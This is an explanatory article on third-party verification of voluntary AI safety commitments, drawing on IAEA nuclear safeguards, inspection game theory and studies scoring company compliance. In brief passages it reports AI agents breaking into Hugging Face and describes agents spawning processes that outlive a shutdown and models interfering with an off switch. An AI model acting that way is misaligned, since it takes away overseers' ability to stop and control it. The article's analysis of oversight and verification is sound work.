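# Third-party verification of voluntary AI safety commitments, and how verified commitments fared in arms control and peace agreements

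## The commitments, and what it means to verify one

Third-party verification of AI safety commitments means that someone outside an AI company checks whether the company keeps its public promises about the dangers of its models. The promises concern frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. They include testing how useful a model would be to hackers or weapon-makers, hiring auditors, and keeping the means to switch a model off. They are voluntary, meaning that no law or treaty obliges a company to make or keep them. States also make promises of this kind to one another, and diplomats call them politically binding.

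Arms control and peacemaking have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Governments have let foreign inspectors count their missiles, and armed groups have let outside monitors watch them hand over their weapons, because they had made promises they could have broken in secret. AI companies are now making promises of the same kind, and so far they have mostly vouched for their own compliance.

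### Four sets of promises

The oldest commitments date from July 2023, when President Biden brought together the seven companies listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more signed that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and the White House announced one more in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, internal and external red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find out what harm it can do.

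Two clauses in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limit what the companies must do. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover every leading model today, but if it means the time of release, a company releasing the world's second-best model has no obligations under them. All the commitments also lapse once regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and the document doesn't specify whose regulations count. Congress has passed none, but a company could argue that a state or European law has already released it. The document doesn't appoint anyone to settle these questions or verify compliance.

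In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the company's own threshold. The companies agreed to explain publicly what part, if any, outsiders play in the process. That leaves the checking to anyone who chooses to read the frameworks. Outside researchers have found compliance with both the 2023 and the 2024 promises uneven.

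The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, dates from 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) It followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. President Trump signed the accord with six company leaders, named in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI.

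The whole accord fits on one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its core is four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) and keep the models from hacking into other systems;
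- empower an internal team to make sure that those controls operate as intended;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

So the accord does provide for an auditor, but each company hires its own, and the auditor is not an international body. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcing it; "morally binding" was Trump's phrase. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He described the difficulty fairly, though the remark was odd given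 that he had just signed a promise of outside audits.

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord. CNA reported no deadline for the auditor to finish an audit and no requirement to publish it.

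The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call, came out of a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. States and companies signed the same text, and they promised to:

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format;
- comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with "independent third-party evaluation";
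- share information about serious incidents.

The developers among them also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut them down. The declaration neither creates nor names a body to check any of this. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work".

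Counts of the Paris signatories differ. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives six countries and ten companies, as does the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The table follows the Dutch list, which may have grown since, as the declaration remains open to endorsements.

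| Commitment | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; then Apple | None (the US government convened the companies) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (first sixteen) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | None (South Korea and the UK hosted) |
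| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | United States |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris text, and no Chinese company signed either of the 2026 documents. No international body has a mandate to check any of the four, though in September 2026 twenty countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

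### What verifying a promise involves

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is doing what it promised. Monitoring is only the gathering of that evidence, for example by a camera in a weapons store or a program that copies a company's security logs to an auditor. A finding is the verifier's stated conclusion on whether the party is keeping its promise.

Implementation is the promising party's task of putting working measures in place and maintaining them. Enforcement is any consequences the party faces after a verifier finds it in breach. A verifier can do its job well without any power to enforce.

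A third party is a verifier that neither made the promise nor received it. Under the White House accord, a company's internal team and board committee are not third parties, because they belong to the company. The US government isn't one either, because it signed the accord and received the companies' promises. The external auditor is a third party, but its client is the company it audits, so it is reasonable to worry about how independent it can be.

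Checking whether a company kept a promise is also different from testing its model. A company that promises to let outsiders red-team a model keeps that promise by letting them do it, even if they find the model alarming. If it skips the outside testing, it breaks the promise even if the model turns out to be harmless, and a test of the model would not reveal the breach.

### Four questions, from easy to hard

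A verifier can put four questions to almost any safety promise, and each one usually takes more access to answer than the one before:

1. Does the promised document or body exist?
2. Is the promised measure in place?
3. Does it work?
4. Does the party keep it up over time?

Verifiers can often confirm that something a company promised exists by reading documents. Anyone can check online whether the company has published a safety framework, and a signed contract shows that it has hired an auditor. Confirming that a measure is in place requires looking inside the company or trusting someone who has. Confirming that it works requires testing it under conditions like those in which it would matter, and a company may have good reasons to refuse (cost, security, trade secrets) as well as bad ones. Confirming that the company keeps the measure up is hardest, because each finding describes a particular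 day and becomes less reliable afterward.

Outsiders have to follow this order to confirm that a safeguard works, which is slow. But an accident can show the whole world that a safeguard failed, even if no outsider had ever confirmed that it was in place.

The deadlines of 3 December are almost all for things that are easy to verify. For an internal team, a contract with an auditor, an announced process, a set of minimum standards or a board meeting, a verifier only has to check that it exists or took place. The accord also requires the auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is harder. A company could meet every deadline before anyone had determined whether its controls work.

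### One pledge through all four: the shutdown mechanism

The developers who signed in Paris promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise also covers models still in training and models used only by a company's own staff. It is among the most concrete in the declaration, so it is a good one to try to verify.

A verifier first checks that a company's shutdown procedure exists by asking for it and reading it. A serious procedure would specify who may order a shutdown at any hour, what would stop, and how fast. The verifier also has to know which companies to ask. The pledge binds "developers of frontier models", but the declaration does not identify which of the nine companies those are. The pledge may not cover Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other people's models, or Synthesia, which makes AI video. The declaration also does not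 require anyone to publish the procedure, so a member of the public may not be able to confirm even that one exists.

To confirm that the mechanism is in place, the verifier needs a list of every cluster of chips that trains a model, every service that sells access to one and every internal project that uses one, and then needs to check that the mechanism covers them all. The company supplies this list and could omit, by accident or on purpose, an experimental model that only employees use. Such a model leaves almost no trace outside the company, so the company could still show the verifier a working mechanism for everything else.

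"Within their control" narrows the pledge further. Some signatories publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and no company can recall those copies. The phrase is less clear for a model that a company offers through another firm's cloud. The developer can presumably withdraw it, but the other firm owns the machines, so the verifier would want to see who can shut the model down.

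To find out whether the mechanism works, the verifier has to have someone use it, most obviously in a drill, preferably unannounced. An authorised employee gives the order, and the verifier times how long it takes for the last process to stop. The model may then start again by itself, because large computing clusters often restart failed jobs automatically. An agent may also have started programs on other machines, which would keep running after the model had stopped. A sufficiently capable model might interfere with the switch, and concern about such models is much of the reason for wanting one. Drills are also expensive, since halting a training run leaves many chips idle, so a company will be tempted to offer a demonstration on a small system instead. If that succeeded, it would be some evidence about the large system, though how much is hard to judge from outside. No drill can show whether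 an executive would give the order under commercial pressure, such as a week before a product launch.

A company that passes a shutdown drill in January may have a new model, a new data centre and a new head of infrastructure by June, so the result may no longer hold. To keep the finding current, a verifier would need repeat drills and prompt notice of major changes. The declaration sets no schedule for either, and it names no verifier specifically for the shutdown pledge. The closest provision is the developers' promise to support independent evaluation "of models", but such an evaluation can be thorough without testing whether the developer can shut the model down.

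### Why the wording matters

The qualifiers in the full promise on independent evaluation weaken it. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no evaluators can reply that it did not think them appropriate, or that admitting none is its existing practice. No verifier could show otherwise, because the company decides what is appropriate. A promise to give a named evaluator access to each new model for thirty days before release would be narrower, but an outsider could check it by comparing the dates of access and release.

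Small differences in wording matter elsewhere too. The companies say only that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee meets in March has arguably not broken its commitment. The shutdown pledge gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of a fail-safe mechanism, so a company that could only slow a model down, or limit who uses it, might claim to have complied. The official copies of the declaration also differ slightly. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas in which the signatories want urgent results, but the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word.

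A promise can also be unwritten. On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. The leaders were able to put agreements in writing, since at the same summit Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

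The only remaining account of the AI understanding is Bessent's description, which changes within a single interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A system that picks its own targets during an operation already ordered by a general would break the rule about any military decision but comply with the rule about launching operations. Even an inspector with full access to both countries' command centres would not know which of these two rules to check.

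## How a verifier reaches a finding

A verifier needs a written promise, not just an oral understanding, before it can begin. It then goes through roughly six steps. It settles on a rule it can test, receives a declaration (the party's own account of what it holds or does), checks the declaration, searches for anything the party left out, asks the party to explain whatever does not fit, and states a finding.

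Since the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not using nuclear material for bombs, under a system it calls safeguards. Most of those countries have signed binding agreements, which the AI companies have not, but a verifier has to reason in much the same way in both cases.

### A rule the verifier can test

Most countries have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors can't observe an intention, so the standard agreement between these countries and the IAEA sets a narrower objective. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes it as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that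 last phrase, missing plutonium that nobody can account for is enough for a finding, even if inspectors never find a bomb.

The agreement left "significant" and "timely" undefined. In 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for both, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines. The IAEA (2022) still lists the quantities in its *Safeguards Glossary*. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture:

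- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in anything less enriched, which needs more processing before it is any use in a weapon.

This step turns a promise into a rule with a number in it, and it fails if the number is wrong. Cochran argued that the official figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a state with little technical skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kg of plutonium. If he was right, inspectors could meet the official standard perfectly and still miss enough plutonium for two bombs.

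Some AI promises can't yet become testable rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists claims that outsiders could check now or soon, including where a company's computing power is and whether the company followed its declared safety tests. But the board judges current methods for examining a model's inner workings too weak to prove claims about them to outsiders. A verifier could therefore check a company's claim that it ran certain evaluations before release, but can't yet check a claim that its model is aligned.

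### The declaration

A country under safeguards gives the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. A verifier can find a failure of correctness, where an entry is false, or a failure of completeness, where something that belongs on the list is missing.

A verifier begins by asking the inspected party for a declaration, which gives inspectors something definite to compare with what they see and commits the party to one version of events. Countries that have accepted the IAEA's more demanding reporting rules should write "nothing to declare" under any heading where they have nothing to report. A country that did so and turned out to have a secret laboratory could hardly claim to have overlooked the question. AI companies' published safety reports rarely work this way, so a reader who finds no mention of a test can't tell whether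 the company skipped it or ran it and left it out of the report.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) identifies the nearest AI equivalent as a confidential hardware inventory, in which companies would list the chips, servers and networking equipment in each data centre. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because no authority can demand one. She thought persuading companies to voluntarily publish more about their models was somewhat more feasible, but then the company chooses which facts to declare.

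### Checking the declaration

Suppose a country declares a store of 200 cans, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium. It would have to empty ten cans to obtain a significant quantity. The inspectors don't have time to open all 200, so they pick 20 at random.

With N declared items, of which d are false, and n inspected, the chance of catching at least one false item is:

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample the inspectors could draw, and the top counts the samples that contain no empty can. For the 200 cans the fraction is easier to work out by asking whether all ten empty cans lie among the 180 that stay shut:

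180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 0.34

Inspectors who open a tenth of the cans have about a 66% chance of catching the theft. For a 95% chance, they must open 51 cans. The IAEA plans its samples with a simpler approximation, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in the store, β is the highest acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to falsify. For a 95% chance of detection, this formula gives 52 cans. The agency commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance, depending on the case, which for this store would mean opening 5, 14 or 42 cans.

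Sampling works this well only because the country has to falsify ten items. If it needed to falsify only one, inspectors who opened 20 cans would find the false one 10% of the time, and they would need to open 190 to reach 95%. Many AI promises resemble the one-can case. If a company runs 200 models and skips the promised tests on one, that one could be the model that matters, and a verifier would have to check nearly all 200 to be confident of finding it.

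The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a false item when they see it. They would notice an empty can, but the country could instead take 40 g from every can, which also comes to 8 kg. Every can would then be 5% short, and the inspectors would need an accurate measurement to notice. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, using quick ones to look for missing items and slower, more precise ones to look for small shortfalls.

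Plants that handle liquids and powders are harder to verify, because there are no cans to count and every measurement has some error. Cochran gave the example of a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, or 800 kg. An accounting uncertainty of 0.5 to 1% is therefore 4 to 8 kg, up to a whole significant quantity, and some commercial plants are ten times as large. A thief at such a plant needn't falsify any records, since the loss looks like ordinary measurement error. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats checking the overall balance of material and checking the operator's reported data as separate mathematical problems. A country that knows inspectors will do only one of these checks can cheat in a way the other would detect.

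This step produces a list of the entries that match the evidence and those that don't, with a stated probability that a false entry went undetected.

### Searching for what is not on the list

Now suppose the country has ten more cans in a basement and never declared them. The inspectors draw their sample from the 200 on the list, so they have no chance of drawing one from the basement, even if they open all 200. In the formula, d counts only the false items on the list, and here there are none.

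Completeness is harder to verify than correctness. An inspector testing correctness can choose a level of certainty and calculate how many cans to open. Testing completeness means searching places that nobody has listed, so the inspector can't calculate what fraction of them a search has covered. The IAEA concentrated on declared sites until the early 1990s, when the discovery of undeclared programmes, above all Iraq's, forced it to start a programme to verify completeness as well. That programme led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, which requires countries that accept it to report much more and admit inspectors to more places.

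A verifier mainly looks for disagreements between sources. Krawec describes three streams of information: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. If one country reports exporting uranium and the supposed recipient reports no import, the IAEA puts the shipment on a list of unmatched transfers that it sends out each quarter. Inspectors at enrichment plants also swab surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal that the plant has enriched uranium to a higher level than it declared. To hide something, a country has to keep all these sources consistent, including the ones it doesn't control.

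A verifier could cross-check AI companies' claims in similar ways. A cloud provider's bills might show a large training run that a developer had not declared, and an outside tester's records might show a model missing from the company's list. Employees may be the best source, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of its four routes to verification. Krawec's most feasible proposal is a public database of company announcements, leaks, patents and hardware shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. It could start without any company's consent, but she accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. A company that wanted to hide a model would avoid mentioning it in the sources the database collects.

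This step produces either a lead or no indication of anything undeclared. The strength of "no indication" as evidence depends on how thoroughly the verifier searched and whether something undeclared would have left traces.

### Asking for an explanation

Most discrepancies have innocent causes, such as mistyped numbers, drifting scales and missing logs. A verifier that treats every discrepancy as cheating will mostly accuse honest parties, even if its tests are good.

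A hypothetical verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 2% are false. Its test catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, or about 27%. True claims outnumber false ones so heavily that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the alarms. A verifier can improve on this by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a claim. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of true claims, a rate the IAEA gives as typical for its own accounting tests, there would be about ten false alarms and nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be real. However, requiring stronger evidence usually means missing more cheating. The verifier can instead check the 67 flagged claims again with a different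 test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones remain. The share that is real rises to 87%, but the verifier now catches 81% of the false claims instead of 90%.

Asking the party about a discrepancy is in effect another test, and it usually takes little effort. The IAEA normally reports to the country within 60 days of an inspection, listing any discrepancies and whether the country has resolved them. An inconsistency in the records may turn out to be a clerical error, which closes the matter. If follow-up doesn't resolve the inconsistency, it becomes a possible anomaly, meaning that it might result from diversion or that it stops the agency from reaching a conclusion.

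The obvious weakness is that a guilty party can offer an explanation too. A company may blame an outage for a gap in its logs, and a verifier without access to the maintenance records has little choice but to take its word. A party can also stall. The IAEA partly addresses this by counting a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, along with any failure to reach a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". So a country can't get a clean result by keeping the inspectors out. AI auditors would benefit from doing the same, since even a justified refusal leaves them no better informed.

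### Stating the finding

At the IAEA, a group of analysts assembles all available information about a country and proposes a conclusion, which other committees inside the agency review. The agency acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance. For countries under the fullest safeguards, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It does so only if it has found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

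The IAEA's findings can be much narrower than they sound. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and almost everyone believes that Israel does too. The finding is still correct, because these countries' agreements cover only particular materials and facilities, which do not include the weapons programmes.

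An AI auditor could correctly write, "we found no untested releases among the twelve models the company showed us", and the company's press release might shorten this to "independent auditors confirm that we test all our models". To make that harder, a finding needs to include what the verifier examined, what it asked for and did not get, and how likely it was to notice a breach. The verifier also needs a third option besides "kept" and "broken" for cases where it could not determine the answer.

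### Why a party might not cheat

Verification can also work before anyone has cheated, by making cheating a bad bet. Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, begins with ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare and risks a fine. If only money matters, the passenger will dodge the fare whenever

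gain > probability of detection × penalty

If a public transport fare is €3 and the fine for dodging it is €60, checking one passenger in twenty removes the average gain from dodging. A verifier therefore doesn't need to catch everyone if the penalty is large compared with the gain, but its checks do need to be unpredictable. Munich's city treasurer said that fines covered only about half the cost of the city's ticket inspectors, and Avenhaus suggested that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors as they approached.

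A fare dodger keeps the ride even if caught. In Avenhaus's model of an arms agreement, a country gains from cheating only if it escapes detection, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. That chance only has to exceed gain ÷ (gain + penalty). The difference matters a great deal when penalties are small. For example, if cheating is worth 40 and the penalty is 10, a chance of detection above 80% deters a cheat who would lose the gain if caught, but even certain detection doesn't deter one who would keep it. A company that skipped a promised test and reached the market two months early would probably keep most of the customers it won, so it looks more like the fare dodger. Better auditing could not deter it unless the penalty were larger than those two months were worth, and the penalty depends on what happens after a finding.

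The simple rule also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors respond to how much cheating they expect. Spengler, of the University of York, recounts the political scientist George Tsebelis's finding that, when inspectors respond this way, raising the penalty does not reduce crime. Roughly, a higher penalty discourages offenders, the inspectors relax because there is less to catch, and offending becomes attractive again. Avenhaus found a related problem with false alarms, which harm both sides. Inspectors who were sure that a country was honest would prefer to skip inspections to avoid a false alarm, but without inspections the country would cheat.

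His solution was for the inspectors to commit publicly to an inspection plan. The country then knows that they won't relax, so honesty becomes its best choice. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) showed that committing to a random schedule makes the other side comply, but only "as long as inspections remain". If an auditor's contract allows three visits a year, the company being audited may stop complying after the third.

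Most parties may never calculate any of this. An IAEA booklet says that deterrence is relevant in "very few cases, if any", and puts more weight on reassuring countries that their neighbours are honest. Avenhaus had heard diplomats complain that theorists always assume cheating. He replied that to show that honesty is a country's best choice, one has to work out what would happen if it cheated. His reply seems right for deliberate cheating, but it doesn't help with carelessness. A company that has lost track of which models its staff are using may break a promise without weighing the odds.

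### Effective verification

No verifier catches every breach, so arms control negotiators use a more modest standard. Verification is effective if it would catch a significant violation in time for the other parties to respond. The IAEA's two sets of numbers are an attempt to meet it. The quantities define "significant", and a set of target detection times, which the IAEA gave in the 2001 edition of its glossary, defines "in time":

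| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency may allow itself more time in countries where it has concluded that nothing is undeclared. The conversion times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

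In the top row, the country finishes well before the deadline for detection. Cochran found this puzzling because he thought 7 to 10 days was realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could not write their report and get it through the agency's board to the UN Security Council in that time. Detection, deliberation and response must all fit into the time available, but the IAEA's targets cover only detection.

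Nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. The size of a training run is the obvious candidate, because outsiders can try to measure it. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, a limit set at the frontier today would be a sixteenth of the frontier in two years, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. A limit on what a model can do would be closer to what people fear, but it depends on disputed tests. Significant breaches are even harder to define when the commitment is to test models, because how much a skipped test matters depends on whether the model is dangerous, which the test was supposed to show.

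How soon a verifier must detect a violation depends on the commitment. If a company fails to set up a board committee, a verifier can find out three months later and little is lost. A monthly check might catch a forbidden training run that lasts for months early enough to stop it, if someone were ready to act on the finding. But anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them in hours. Finding a leak afterward is too late to contain it, so the verifier has to check the security beforehand.

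One way to check the promise to give an outside evaluator thirty days with each model before release is to compare the dates a month after release. A verifier that does this will catch every breach, but only after the public has the model. That may still be enough to deter breaches. Avenhaus studied whether inspectors who make one thorough visit at the end of the year, certain to reveal any cheating, should add quicker visits during the year. If the penalty exceeds what a party can gain from a whole year of cheating, they don't need to, because the party won't cheat and the extra visits will only add false alarms. But *Timely inspection and deterrence* deals with agreements that have a "critical time", after which detection no longer meets the agreement's purpose. If the thirty days are meant to keep a dangerous model from the public, the critical time ends at release, and the verifier has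 to see proof of the testing before then.

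## Checking company promises through documents and audits

Outsiders can check some of an AI company's promises by reading what the company publishes. This takes few resources and lets one team compare many companies, but it can't cover anything a company keeps private. If a company grants a reviewer inside access, the reviewer can also read internal records and question staff, though the company decides how much the reviewer sees.

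### Scoring companies from what they publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments first announced in 2023. The White House never specified what a company must do to satisfy the commitments, so the team first divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

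A company received a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The team used only what companies had released by the end of 2024. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. They put much of the disagreement down to the vague wording of the commitments.

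The companies averaged 53%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple satisfied four (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

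The team doubted that extra time explained the difference, because both groups had had at least fifteen months. It suggested instead that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices better. That seems likely, since some of the later signatories barely develop their own models and have few weights to protect. Large developers probably also have more people to write reports, which helps when only written evidence counts.

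Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated having an insider-threat programme. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, averaging 34%, and half scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse than silence about security, because a company that offers rewards has every reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the team's standard for sharing information with the government.

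The highest average score, 92%, was for watermarking and similar methods of showing that a picture or recording came from an AI. This average is misleadingly high, because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of these received full marks for having nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Every company kept its promise to report its models' capabilities, which also helps with marketing.

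### What a zero means

A zero means that the team found no public document good enough to prove the point, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing anything. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights might also help a thief. The 17% is therefore a better estimate of how many companies have disclosed how they protect their weights than of how many protect them. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

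Scores of one also need careful interpretation. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The team gave only seven the further point for a forum that shares information about risks, since it wasn't clear that the consortium did so. The team also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse there.

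Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the team gave this point only for sharing information that was not public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it. The team praised the page as a model for others, but noted that it doesn't prove Anthropic met their standard.

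Even a perfect score would not show that a commitment had changed anything, because the company might have done the same without signing. The team suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part of it. Nuclear inspectors start from this kind of declaration. If companies also had to describe what they did before they signed, the report could show what was new.

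The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, based its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on public documents and a survey sent to nine companies, five of which answered. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence covering 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

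These grades reflect how good the panel thinks a company's practices are, not whether the company kept its commitments. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, an endorsement that none of the four sets of commitments requires. DeepSeek's F does not show that it broke any of these commitments, because it signed none of them.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

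Checking whether a company has published a document at all should be easier. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of 10 February 2025. Three days before the summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined the original sixteen, so some counts are out of sixteen and others out of twenty.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed eleven published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in early 2025, including a draft from xAI. Ten of the eleven came from the original sixteen signatories. Seven of the twenty signatories had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. METR later added Nvidia, bringing the total to twelve.

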